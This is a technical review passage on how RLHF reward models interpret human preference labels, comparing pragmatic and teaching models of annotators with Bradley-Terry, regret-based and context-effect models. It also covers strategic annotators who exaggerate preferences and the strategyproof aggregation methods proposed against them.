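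The learner can reduce the drift with an understanding statement, which reports something it already knows. In this system, the statement is also a pair with the better option marked. If the learner shows the teacher a pair that rules out the 12 discarded candidates, the teacher's view is correct again and the next pair can narrow down the remaining four.

Mirenzi and Admoni have the learner keep an estimate of what the teacher thinks the learner knows, and report the true statement that would most correct the teacher's belief according to that estimate. The figure of 0.95 in the table is for these targeted statements. The learner could also summarise its average belief, though the teacher may already know most of that. These summaries helped with 10 weights, but did no better than saying nothing with 20 or more.

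The calculation in bits is exact only if every answer is correct and the learner rules out all contradicted candidates. The simulated learners only lowered the probability of those candidates, so the simulations test whether less drift leads to faster learning, not the exact number of bits.

### How people respond to understanding statements

*Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (2025) introduced the idea that a learner should track what its teacher thinks it knows, and points out that confusing feedback can leave teachers with false beliefs about the learner. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) tested this idea in *What Do You Think I Think?* with 30 people who taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins.

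To teach a rule about shape, the teacher has to sort cards by shape and also choose cards that show the rule isn't about colour, fill or number. Callaghan and colleagues expected people to neglect such cards. When the learner detected signs of this, it told the teacher, for example, that they seemed to be teaching it about shape but that the rule could still be about fill.

People then placed more informative cards than they did with learners that reported only their own uncertainty. The amount of feedback alone does not explain this, since the other learners could also give two statements at a time. People rated the feedback as more useful, but they were not significantly more confident in their teaching and did not finish significantly sooner. Many said the learners were equally easy to teach or indistinguishable.

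In Mirenzi and Admoni's study, 101 participants taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. A picture showed them the correct arrangement. They took turns with a simulated teacher whose pairs they could not see. Each participant taught under three conditions: with targeted statements, with summaries of the robot's average belief, and with no statements.

The robot's final beliefs were closest to the truth with targeted statements, but the effects were small, averaging 0.30 standard deviations over no statements and 0.24 over summaries. If individual differences are normally distributed, about 62% of people did better with targeted statements than with none. The final beliefs also reflect what the simulated teacher taught. In participants' own rounds, targeted statements improved progress by 0.24 standard deviations over no statements and by 0.07 over summaries,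 and the difference from summaries was not statistically significant. These results give some evidence that telling people what the robot knows helps them teach, but little evidence that a model of the teacher's beliefs makes those reports more useful.

Participants also completed two blocks in which the learner chose the pairs, but the paper does not analyse them. The claim that teachers need half as many rounds as a learner is therefore based on simulated teachers, which search for the pair that rules out the most candidates. People may choose much less informative pairs. Mirenzi and Admoni cite earlier research in which demonstrations selected by an algorithm taught a reward function far faster than demonstrations that people chose naturally.

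## How pragmatic models differ from Bradley-Terry

An annotator who only picks the better option in a given pair can still use that choice to teach, so a pedagogic annotator's labels may differ from those of a literal annotator with the same preferences. Whether the labels differ depends on what the observer already believes about the pair. The first few calculations here are illustrations derived from the formulas, not measurements of people.

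### When the labels are the same

Suppose the observer starts with two equally likely candidate reward functions, one in which A is better by Δ and one in which B is better by Δ. As in the first Bradley-Terry example, a literal observer who assumes β = 1 has a belief of σ(Δ) in the first candidate after seeing A, and σ(−Δ) after seeing B. A pedagogic chooser who prefers A raises these beliefs to the power α and rescales:

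P(A) = σ(Δ)^α / (σ(Δ)^α + σ(−Δ)^α) = σ(αΔ)

The last step works because σ(Δ) / σ(−Δ) = exp(Δ). The result is the Bradley-Terry formula with α in place of the rationality parameter β. With Δ = 1, a pedagogic chooser picks A 73% of the time at α = 1 and 95% of the time at α = 3, the same rates as a literal chooser with β = 1 and β = 3. Another level of reasoning only replaces α with α².

A developer could not tell these two choosers apart from their labels, however many there were. A developer who wrongly assumes a literal chooser with β = 1 would overestimate the reward gap by a factor of three but still get the ranking right. It might help to have the same people label similar pairs when nobody is learning from them, since teachers should be more consistent when they teach. But people who try harder when the labels matter would also be more consistent in that case.

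### When the labels differ

Now suppose the observer knows that A is better but not by how much. The preference is either weak (A better by 0.2) or strong (A better by 2), again with equal probability. A literal chooser picks A 55% of the time if the preference is weak and 88% of the time if it is strong.

A weak preference makes a pick of B more likely, so the literal observer's belief in "weak" rises to 0.79 after B and falls to 0.38 after A. A purely informative chooser with the weak preference therefore has a reason to pick B. At α = 1, this chooser picks A with probability 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.79), or about 33%.

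| True preference | Literal chooser picks A | Pedagogic, α = 1 | Pedagogic, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better by 0.2 | 55% | 33% | 10% |
| A better by 2 | 88% | 75% | 96% |

One formula covers both this case and the symmetric one. If g is the true gap, then

P(A) = σ(α × (g − f))

where f is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), of the probability p that the observer gives to A being picked before seeing the label. It holds for any number of candidates and any prior. In the symmetric case the observer expects A and B equally often, so f is 0 and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. In the second case the observer expects A 71.5% of the time, so f is 0.92 and a gap of 0.2 turns into −0.72. The pedagogic chooser reports how far the truth departs from the observer's expectation.

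### What Bradley-Terry learns from such labels

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss brings the model's predicted choice rates as close as possible to the actual rates for each pair, however the labels were produced. If people pick A 33% of the time, the fitted reward for B is 0.72 higher than for A. If they pick A 75% of the time, the fitted reward for A is higher by 1.08 instead of 2.

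Reading the labels literally only partly explains the mistake. A literal observer who considered only the two candidate gaps, 0.2 and 2, would settle on the right one in both cases after enough labels, though only narrowly in the strong case. The ranking flips because the chooser believes the observer already knows that A is better, while the developer's reward model allows any gap, including negative ones.

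A Bradley-Terry model can fit pragmatic choices well and still rank the answers wrongly. Suppose answer A is better than B by 0.2 and B is better than C by 0.2, and the annotators think the observer knows this order and is unsure only whether each gap is 0.2 or 2. At α = 1, and with the observer's beliefs held fixed, the annotators pick B over A 67% of the time, C over B 67% and C over A 79%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons matches all three rates to within one percentage point, but it ranks the answers in reverse order.

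Pukdee and colleagues give another reason not to treat a good fit as evidence about psychology. If a developer builds each pair by independently drawing the "preferred" answer from one generator and the "rejected" answer from another, the data fit Bradley-Terry exactly, even though nobody compared the answers. The learned score of an answer is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first generator to its probability under the second.

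### Why people may not choose this way

A chooser who also cares about the task has a reason to pick what they like. Suppose a chatbot user will keep whichever answer they pick. With the teaching bonus from the lawn example, the log-odds of picking A with the weak preference are

0.2 + κ × (0.38 − 0.79)

so the user picks A more often than B unless κ, the value they place on informing the observer, is above about 0.49 points. A paid annotator keeps neither answer, so this restraint is weaker for them. They may still feel that marking the worse answer as better is dishonest, or simply wrong.

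If the observer will only choose between A and B again, a chooser who cares only about that later choice has no reason to signal a weak preference, because A is better whether the preference is weak or strong. The strength of the preference matters when there is a trade-off. Suppose that choosing A next time means giving up 1 point. An observer who saw the chooser pick A will give up the point, and one who saw the chooser pick B will not. A chooser with the weak preference would be 0.8 points worse off if the observer chose A, so it makes sense for them to pick B now.

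The larger obstacle is that the chooser has to know f. Suppose the observer in the second example also considered the mirror-image candidates, in which B is better by 0.2 or by 2. It would then expect A and B equally often, f would be 0, and a chooser with α = 1 would pick A 55% of the time, like a literal one. The same holds for an annotator who assumes that the model has not yet learned anything about the two answers. Most annotators label answers in batches and never see the reward model's predictions, so this may be their most natural assumption, if they think about the model at all.

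When the observer already knows the exact gap, f equals g and neither label is informative, so the purely informative chooser picks a label at random. An annotator seems unlikely to do that on an easy pair.

Annotators with a weak preference also often have a better way to express it, such as an option marked "slightly better". Wu recommends recording confidence alongside choices because of choice blindness. Measuring preference strength would also remove most of the reason to pick B.

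### Context effects

People's comparisons depart from the Bradley-Terry model, and researchers have tested several explanations that don't involve teaching. One is that people's choices between two options depend on what else is available. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two trips that both include free coffee, where 70% of people choose Paris and 30% choose London. Adding a third option, London without the coffee, might raise the share choosing London with coffee to 40%. No reward function can produce this increase under the Boltzmann rule, because adding an option can only lower the shares of the others.

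Their model attributes such effects to how people judge value. The chooser has a noisy impression of what each option is worth and also compares the options feature by feature, with occasional mistakes. They then pick the option with the highest expected value given both the impressions and the comparisons. London with coffee clearly beats another option, which is mild evidence that it is good. Similar effects occur in jays and honeybees, which probably don't consider what an observer will infer.

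De Peuter and colleagues tested two versions of the model on four sets of human choices. They compared them with Bradley-Terry and with the Linear Context Logit, a simpler extension in which the weight on each feature shifts with the average features of the options on show. The table gives the total log loss on choices held back from fitting, where lower is better:

| Choices between | Bradley-Terry | Linear Context Logit | Cognitive model | Cognitive model with shifting weights |
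|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Two voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Six cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Three properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

Both versions of the cognitive model beat Bradley-Terry on every dataset, by 1% to 6%. The plain version loses to the simpler extension on voting districts and cars, though the difference for cars is not statistically significant. With shifting weights added, the model no longer loses on voting districts but still does on cars. The team suspects that the car data contained too few sets of options to train the model properly.

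Models that differ little in how well they predict choices can infer very different rewards. In the voting-district data, people judged which of two districts was more compact, and separate groups ranked whole sets of districts. The rankings implied by the Bradley-Terry rewards had an agreement of only 0.16 with those groups' rankings, where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation. The Linear Context Logit reached 0.29, and the plain cognitive model reached 0.62 even though it had predicted the choices less well than the Linear Context Logit. There were only six such rankings, and the team built some prior knowledge into the cognitive model's fit. Still, a comparison of a pragmatic model with Bradley-Terry should also check the rewards they recover, since the model that predicts labels better may be less accurate about what people value.

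### Judging decisions instead of summed reward

For clips of behaviour, the doubtful assumption may be what people are comparing. Christiano and colleagues added up the reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible, which they call regret. When actions have predictable results,

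regret = best total possible from the start − (reward during the clip + best total possible from where it ends)

and the probability of preferring clip A is σ(regret of B − regret of A).

Suppose a van loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination. One clip shows two steps towards the destination and another shows two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the usual model predicts that people prefer each clip 50% of the time. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because the van has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model therefore predicts that people prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

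Knox and colleagues taught people the point values in a delivery game, expressed as dollars, and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model predicted choices better, but it still typically gave only about 57% probability to the label a person chose, against 54% for summed reward. When there were few comparisons, reward functions learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with summed reward, but with many comparisons both always did.

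Regret labels can also contain information that summed-reward labels lack. If every step in the van example earned 1 point instead of losing 1, the best plan would be to avoid the destination forever. But comparing equally long clips by summed reward would give the same results, since both totals would rise by the same amount. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret labels are always enough to identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one.

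These data are consistent with teaching but can be explained without it. Someone who wanted to teach the van to drive would presumably favour the clip with better decisions, but a literal chooser who cares where the van ends up would make the same choice without thinking of a learner.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the pragmatic account. It proposes that labels depend on what people believe the trained machine will be able to do. In its example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver but possibly fatal for a mediocre one. The model replaces "best total possible" with the total the labeller expects from this learner. In the paper's experiment, simple prompts about an agent's abilities changed people's labels. So people sometimes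 think about the learner when they label, but these labellers consider its skill, not what it will infer from them.

Regret matters less when people compare single chatbot answers. As Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treating each answer as one step removes most of the difference between the models. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to multi-step reasoning, where someone judging an unfinished solution has to imagine how it could continue.

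### Fitting the rationality parameter

The simplest alternative to a pragmatic model changes only β. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) estimate a separate β for each kind of feedback. They give people a known reward function, ask them to give feedback as if it were their own, and find the β that makes the answers most probable. In simulations, using the estimated β led to better rewards than using the default of 1, especially when the simulated people were erratic.

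Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. Suppose someone mistakenly picks an option whose reward is lower by 2. Under the true reward function, an observer with β = 1 assigns that choice a probability of 12%, while one with β = 3 assigns it 0.25%, so a single mistake nearly rules out the true reward function. Setting β too low mostly leaves the observer less certain than it could be.

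A fitted β also helped with some systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, but not with optimism, where people overestimate the chance of good outcomes. It also affected what kind of feedback to request. Jeon and colleagues had found it better to request demonstrations first, but Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative when people are erratic, even if they are equally erratic at both. The evidence from real people is limited. In a study with seven participants, fitting β helped with demonstrations, which were hard to give because the control interface was slippery. It made little difference to comparisons because people answered them almost perfectly.

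In the symmetric case, the two models differ only in β, so fitting β would account for the whole effect of teaching. Fitting β cannot account for the effect in the weak-or-strong case, where someone who prefers A may pick it less than half the time, because no positive β produces that behavior.

### When no reward function fits

Some failures come from pooling different people's choices. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use such a cycle to show that pooled labels may fit no reward function, even when every annotator chooses literally and has consistent preferences. Giving the reward model a more detailed description of each answer can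 expose more cycles, because the model then has to distinguish answers it used to treat as the same. In their tests, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

All of these failures can be explained without pragmatics. Annotators may still sometimes teach, but a developer whose labels fit Bradley-Terry badly should first suspect context, regret, varying care and disagreement, because data supports each of them.

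### Changing the choosers instead

A developer can also try to make people choose the way the model assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this in the delivery game, aiming for choices based on either summed reward or regret.

Showing people each clip's summed reward or regret while they compared clips moved their labels towards that measure and improved the learned rewards, but this works only if the developer already knows the reward function. Training people to calculate the measure themselves also changed their labels. However, labels from people trained on summed reward led to worse reward functions than labels from untrained people. The team attributes this to the missing information that Knox and colleagues had identified, so getting people to match a model helps little if the model's ideal labels contain too little information about the reward.

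Training was also hard to transfer between games. People who learned to calculate regret in one game and then labelled clips from another gave labels no closer to the regret model than those of untrained people. The team suspects fatigue, though the untrained group already fitted the model well, which left less room for improvement. Even so, the trained group's labels produced better reward functions.

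Rewording the question is much easier. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved labels slightly but significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no significant difference. In a version of the game with random teleporting, a question meant to promote a third model moved labels significantly towards regret instead. The training and wording experiments had only 9 or 10 people per group, so the details could easily change with more participants.

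None of these interventions told people to ignore what the algorithm would conclude. An instruction such as "mark the answer you like better, even if the difference is tiny" would be an easy way to encourage literal labels, but its effect on annotators is unknown.

### Computing cost and data needs

| Model | Needed besides the labels | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry with fitted β | About 20 answers per kind of feedback under known reward functions | Very little |
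| Context effects | Many sets of options, or a way to generate them | Training two neural networks in advance |
| Regret | A model of how actions change the situation | Estimating the best possible future under each candidate reward function |
| Pragmatic | What the chooser thinks the observer believes | Scoring every pair under many candidate reward functions |

De Peuter and colleagues need the two networks because an exact calculation would have to average over everything the chooser might have noticed. The networks work only for a fixed number of options. Once trained, the model learned individuals' preferences quickly. On the property data, it predicted each person's remaining choices better than the models it was compared with, at every point up to 25 questions per person.

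Computing regret exactly would require solving the whole planning problem again each time training adjusts the rewards. Knox and colleagues avoid this by recording in advance what a range of driving policies would encounter, such as coins and roadblocks. For any new set of point values, they can then quickly find which of those policies does best. This works if the reward is a weighted sum of such features and the policies are varied enough.

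The pragmatic model involves nested reasoning but takes less computation than one might expect. For each pair of options compared, the formula with f requires only the observer's forecast, which is an average over candidate reward functions. With a large neural reward model, a developer could approximate this forecast by training ten reward models and averaging their predictions, which would take about ten times as much computation as using one.

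The pragmatic model is hard to find data for because it depends on the forecast, f, that the chooser attributes to the observer, which nobody records. If f can take any value for each pair, the model can explain every possible set of labels, so ordinary preference datasets cannot test it.

### An experiment that would decide

No published study appears to have compared a nested pragmatic model with Bradley-Terry on the same human comparisons. Ho and colleagues fitted literal and pedagogic models to the same paths in the tile game, but those paths were demonstrations rather than comparisons. Participants in Mirenzi and Admoni's experiment built the arrangements they compared, so their teaching could have influenced both the pairs and the labels.

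An experiment could distinguish these models by controlling what annotators think the observer believes. It could teach them a reward function in dollars, as Knox and colleagues did, and give everyone the same pairs. Half would be told that the observer already expects A to be better and is unsure only by how much, and the other half that it has no idea which is better. Bradley-Terry predicts the same labels from both groups, and so do the models based on context, regret or a fitted β, because none of them includes the observer's beliefs. The pragmatic model predicts that the first group will pick A less often when A is only slightly better. Both groups should get the same description of the observer's abilities, given what Dandekar and colleagues found. A third group, told that nobody will learn from their labels, would show how people choose when they aren't teaching anyone.

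If people were purely informative with α = 1, the first group would pick A 33% of the time and the second group 55% of the time on a pair with a gap of 0.2. With one label per person, about 75 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If the observer's beliefs only lowered the rate from 55% to 50%, the experiment would need about 1,560 people per group for the same chance.

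## What happens when the model of the chooser is wrong

A developer who doesn't know whether people are teaching can guess wrong in two ways. The developer can use a pragmatic observer, which assumes people are teaching, with a literal chooser, or use a literal observer with a pedagogic chooser. Milli and Dragan proved that in any game where the chooser and the observer share a payoff, the first mistake never leaves the pair better off than the second.

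Write U(chooser, observer) for the average payoff a pair earns. The payoff can be the reward from the observer's later actions, or simply the chance that the observer names the right reward function. The full ranking is

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

and each inequality has a one-line proof:

1. The pragmatic observer is the best response to a pedagogic chooser, so no other observer does better with that chooser.
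2. The pedagogic chooser does at least as well with a literal observer as the literal chooser does. Milli and Dragan assume this as part of what teaching means.
3. The literal observer is the best response to a literal chooser, so the pragmatic observer cannot do better with that chooser.

The two mistakes are the second and fourth terms. The proof holds even if the chooser teaches clumsily, as long as the teaching helps.

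The second step can fail even when the chooser follows a standard formula for teaching. Suppose someone wants either tea or coffee, with equal probability. A literal chooser points at the right tin 98% of the time, at the wrong one 1% of the time and at neither 1% of the time. A literal observer guesses this chooser's drink correctly 98.5% of the time. The purely informative chooser with α = 1 weights each option by the literal observer's belief in the truth, which is 0.99 for the right tin, 0.5 for neither and 0.01 for the wrong one. This chooser points at neither tin a third of the time, and the literal observer's accuracy falls to 83%. A pragmatic observer would make the same guesses as the literal one, so it would still be right 98.5% of the time with a literal chooser. The ranking fails because this is higher than 83%. The proof therefore covers only teachers who help a literal observer,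 as the teachers in Ho and colleagues' tile experiment did with a literal algorithm.

### How many choosers have to be teaching

The ranking compares two mistakes, while a developer has to compare two observers, each of which may meet both kinds of chooser. The pragmatic observer gains something when the chooser is pedagogic and loses something when the chooser is literal. It is better on average only if the share of pedagogic choosers exceeds

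break-even share = loss with literal choosers / (loss with literal choosers + gain with pedagogic choosers)

The proof does not cover this share. The block-building game shows how high it can be. Goal 1 needs both new blocks at the side, and goal 2 needs one at the side and one on top. Each block earns or loses 1 point. Suppose the robot gives goal 1 a prior of 0.1 and nobody makes mistakes. The payoffs below are calculated from the rules of the game, and neither paper reports them.

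| Chooser | Observer | Payoff if goal 1 (10%) | Payoff if goal 2 (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |

As before, the literal robot always completes goal 2, while the pragmatic robot takes a block at the side as a signal for goal 1. When a literal chooser wants goal 2, the pragmatic robot is therefore wrong half the time.

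The pragmatic robot scores 0.2 points higher than the literal robot with pedagogic choosers and 0.7 points lower with literal ones. It is therefore the better choice only if more than 0.7/0.9, or about 78%, of choosers are pedagogic.

The break-even share depends heavily on the prior b. For b below 1/3, the same calculation gives a share of (1 − 3b)/(1 − b), which is 89% at b = 0.05, 50% at 0.2 and 14% at 0.3. Above 1/3, the two robots act identically. The pragmatic assumption is most dangerous when it lets one ambiguous action overturn a strong, well-founded expectation.

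A robot that knew what share of choosers were teachers could use Bayes' rule to account for both kinds of chooser, instead of assuming that all of them were one kind. It would switch from the literal robot's response to the pragmatic robot's when that share reached exactly 7/9. The problem is partly that robots don't know the share, and partly that their model of the teachers may be wrong even when they do.

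### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on the paths from the tile experiment, in which some participants did the task and others showed it to a learner. Each observer started with equal probabilities for the eight possible reward functions, updated them after every step, and then selected the most likely one. The pragmatic observer modeled choosers as adding a teaching bonus to the task reward. Its parameters came from earlier work by Ho and colleagues, who had picked them to fit these same demonstrations.

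As the theory predicts, the pragmatic observer was significantly less accurate with people doing the task than the literal observer was with people teaching. With people who were teaching, the literal observer was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one, but that difference was not statistically significant. The safest reading is that the pragmatic model brought no detectable benefit in the situation it was built for. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic observer was the more accurate one, as expected.

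They suspected that some of the people asked to teach had not done so. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the participants doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. With about 30 people in each group, the 95% interval around the 70.0% runs from roughly 52% to 83%. If 70% of people in the block game above were teachers, the pragmatic robot would average 1.73 points and the literal one 1.8. These participants were also told to teach and offered a bonus for doing it, so the share of teachers among ordinary users may well be lower.

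Milli and Dragan simulated groups in which only 70% of people followed the pedagogic model. The pragmatic observer's accuracy dropped by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal observer's hardly changed.

Another model assumes that each person mixes the two styles, choosing each step from the pedagogic model with some probability and otherwise from the literal one. The best single probability for the whole group was 0.5. Even 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than 0 or 1, probably because a pure model gives almost no probability to some steps that people took, and mixing in a little of the other model makes those steps more probable. In simulation, the pragmatic observer was still 97% accurate when everyone's probability was 0.5. Its accuracy again fell to 90% when each person had a separate probability, many of them near 0 or 1.

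Mixed styles therefore explain only part of the result. At 90%, the pragmatic observer would still have beaten the literal one, but with real people it didn't. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the pedagogic model in ways that nobody has identified, and that the literal observer is more robust to these departures. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on one experiment with one model of teaching and eight reward functions. It is less secure for other tasks, and a better model of teachers might change the result.

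### Why better predictions can give worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried giving the pragmatic observer a more accurate model of people. They had it assume the mixed model, which predicted people's steps much better, but the observer's accuracy did not improve.

They use nine observations to show how this can happen. There are two reward functions and three possible behaviours, X, Y and Z:

| | X | Y | Z |
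|---|---|---|---|
| Observed with reward function 1 | 2 times | 1 time | never |
| Observed with reward function 2 | never | 2 times | 4 times |
| Both models, reward function 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| First model, reward function 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second model, reward function 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model matches the counts exactly. It gives the nine behaviours a joint probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, four times the probability the second model gives them.

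Now run both models backwards from even odds. X and Z settle the question under either model, so only the three cases of Y matter. The first model gives each reward function a probability of 1/2 after Y, and the true answers in those three cases get (1/2)³ = 1/8. The second model gives 1/3 to reward function 1 and 2/3 to reward function 2, so the true answers get 1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/27. The second model predicts worse and infers better. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would make the product 8/81 and reverse the conclusion.)

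The second model does better in this example because the observer's prior is wrong. Reward function 2 accounts for six of the nine observations, but the observer starts from even odds, and the second model's error about behaviour happens to cancel the error in the prior. If the observer started from 1/3 and 2/3 instead, the first model would score 4/27 and the second only 16/125. An exact model of behaviour combined with the right prior gives the best inferences on average.

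Of two inexact models, the one that predicts choices better may be better or worse at inferring the reward function, even with the right prior. A prediction score depends on every detail of what people do, but an inference depends only on the details that are more likely under one reward function than another. In the lawn example, suppose that 90% of people on the pavement keep to the left, whether or not the grass is allowed. One model includes this habit but assumes that people allowed on the grass take the pavement a quarter of the time. A second model uses the correct figure, half the time, but assumes that only half of the people on the pavement keep left. The first model has the lower average loss, 0.66 against 0.87. But after someone takes the pavement, it gives "allowed" a probability of 1/5, while the second gives the correct probability, 1/3. Similarly, a model of teachers could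 fit well because it predicts their loops and detours, and still misjudge what those imply about the tiles.

Milli and Dragan suggest fitting the model to the inferences directly. This is harder to compute, since every step of the fitting involves all the candidate reward functions. It also requires data from people whose reward functions the developer already knows.

Another remedy is to ask for feedback that the simple model describes well. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) keeps the earlier conclusion that the literal assumption is robust to teaching, then considers people who face temptation. Someone who eats cake whenever it is on the menu may still prefer a menu without it. No number of choices from the menu can distinguish this person from someone who is glad the cake is there, but asking which menu they prefer can, if they foresee their own temptation.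 For recommendations on Twitter, Milli treated one strong signal, such as a request not to see something, as reliable evidence and used it to learn how much likes, clicks and replies reveal about what users value.

### Does a pragmatic robot give people more control?

In 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answered this robustness argument by claiming that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even if its model of them is wrong.

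In the block game with a prior of 0.1, only the pragmatic robot ever builds goal 1. People who know the signal can get either goal from this robot, and people who want goal 1 get it even if they don't know there is a signal. Average payoff does not reflect this advantage, because people who want goal 1 are counted as only a tenth of the total.

Control is less useful to people who don't know they have it, such as the literal choosers in the last row of the payoff table, who average 1.1.

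Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also say that pragmatic robots reduce a known problem of overconfidence in literal robots. In this game, however, the pragmatic robot is overconfident when the chooser is literal. If a literal chooser puts a block at the side, the probability of goal 1 should be 0.18, but the pragmatic robot assigns it 1. The literal robot is underconfident when the chooser is pedagogic, because it assigns 0.18 when it should assign 1.

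The case for control is stronger if people can learn. Suppose someone builds many structures, each with an independent 10% chance of being goal 1, and always signals correctly after the robot's first mistake. They lose 2 points once with the pragmatic robot, but an average of 0.2 points on every structure with the literal robot, because no amount of experience lets them ask it for goal 1. The pragmatic robot therefore catches up after about ten structures. This makes the case for control much stronger for a household robot that one person uses every day, provided that the person can work out what went wrong, than for a reward model trained on labels from people who never see the result.

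### Choosers who want to sway the result

Everything so far assumes that the chooser wants the observer to learn the right reward function. But developers train a single language model on many people's comparisons. If these people disagree about what the model should do, each may prefer it to follow their own taste rather than a fair average.

This example is adapted from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025). Ana and Ben are training an assistant that can answer in a balanced style or a blunt one. The balanced style is worth 0.5 to each of them. The blunt style is worth 0.75 to Ana and nothing to Ben. A developer who wants the highest total picks the balanced style, because it totals 1 and the blunt style totals 0.75. But if Ana claims that the balanced style is worth nothing to her, its reported total falls to 0.5. The developer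 then picks the blunt style, and Ana gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

Ana can do the same thing with ordinary comparisons. At β = 1, an honest Ana picks the blunt answer 56% of the time and Ben 38%, so the blunt answer wins 47% of their pooled comparisons and the balanced style ranks higher. If Ana raises her rate to 68%, the blunt answer wins 53% and the ranking flips. She might have given each of these labels honestly. Together, they are indistinguishable from the labels of a literal annotator whose preference is three times as strong, or of a pedagogic one with α = 3 whose observer starts with no favourite.

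The same incentive exists when people report probabilities. Suppose one worker thinks there is a 60% chance of congestion on a road, another says 30%, and the platform averages their reports. By saying 90%, the first worker raises the average from 45% to 60%.

We don't know how often people do this when they train AI. As evidence that they might, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain and online workers who lie on screening questions to get better-paid tasks. Users who adjust their clicks to influence a music service have a similar motive, but a paid annotator who will never use the model has little reason to do this.

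In theory, one annotator who misreports their preferences can make the result much worse for the group. Suppose ten annotators each value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while an eleventh values A at 0 and B at 0.01. If B has plenty of some feature that nobody cares about, the eleventh can claim to care about it enormously. If the method accepts a claimed value above 10 for B, it chooses B, and the true total value falls from 10 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that an existing method for combining annotators' rewards can end up almost arbitrarily far from the best result. This is a worst case because it sets ten mild preferences against one extreme claim.

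Under some voting rules, annotators can benefit from a subtler lie, such as ranking a strong rival below an answer they like less. Suppose three annotators rank answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The Borda count gives 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second, so B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If two of the first three pretend to prefer C to B, B drops to 5 and A wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recounts a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that standard preference learning implicitly uses the Borda count when labels depend on circumstances missing from the model's input, which can give annotators a reason to misreport.

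### Methods that remove the reason to exaggerate

A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k annotators achieves only 1/k of the best possible total.

By an old theorem about voting, a strategyproof rule for three or more options must follow one fixed voter, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among rules of these kinds. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite answer, worth 1, and share the same second choice, worth 0.99. The second choice would give a total of 9.9, but a rule that follows any one person gives that person's favourite, for a total of about 1.

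Their own method avoids this limit by accepting a slightly weaker guarantee that annotators will answer honestly. It fits a separate reward function to each annotator, then takes the median weight for each feature instead of the mean. If three annotators value brevity at 1, 2 and 6, the mean is 3 and the median is 2. If the third claims 60, the mean jumps to 21 but the median is still 2. The method also allows for estimation error by choosing the behaviour with the best guaranteed result across the plausible medians.

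The proof assumes that the developer can adjust every feature independently. The example with Ana and Ben violates this assumption because the blunt style gives more of what Ana likes only by giving less of what Ben likes, so Ana could gain by lying about a feature she doesn't care about. When the assumption holds, the most anyone can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per annotator. The result approaches the best possible total as annotators and comparisons increase, but part of the error bound grows with k/√n, where k is the number of annotators. If the number of annotators doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant.

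A different approach ignores how strongly people prefer something. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard pooled training produces a model equivalent, in terms of people's welfare, to one that picks a random annotator for each question and copies a label from them. This result holds if people face the same mix of questions in training and in use, and rewards are weighted sums of known features.

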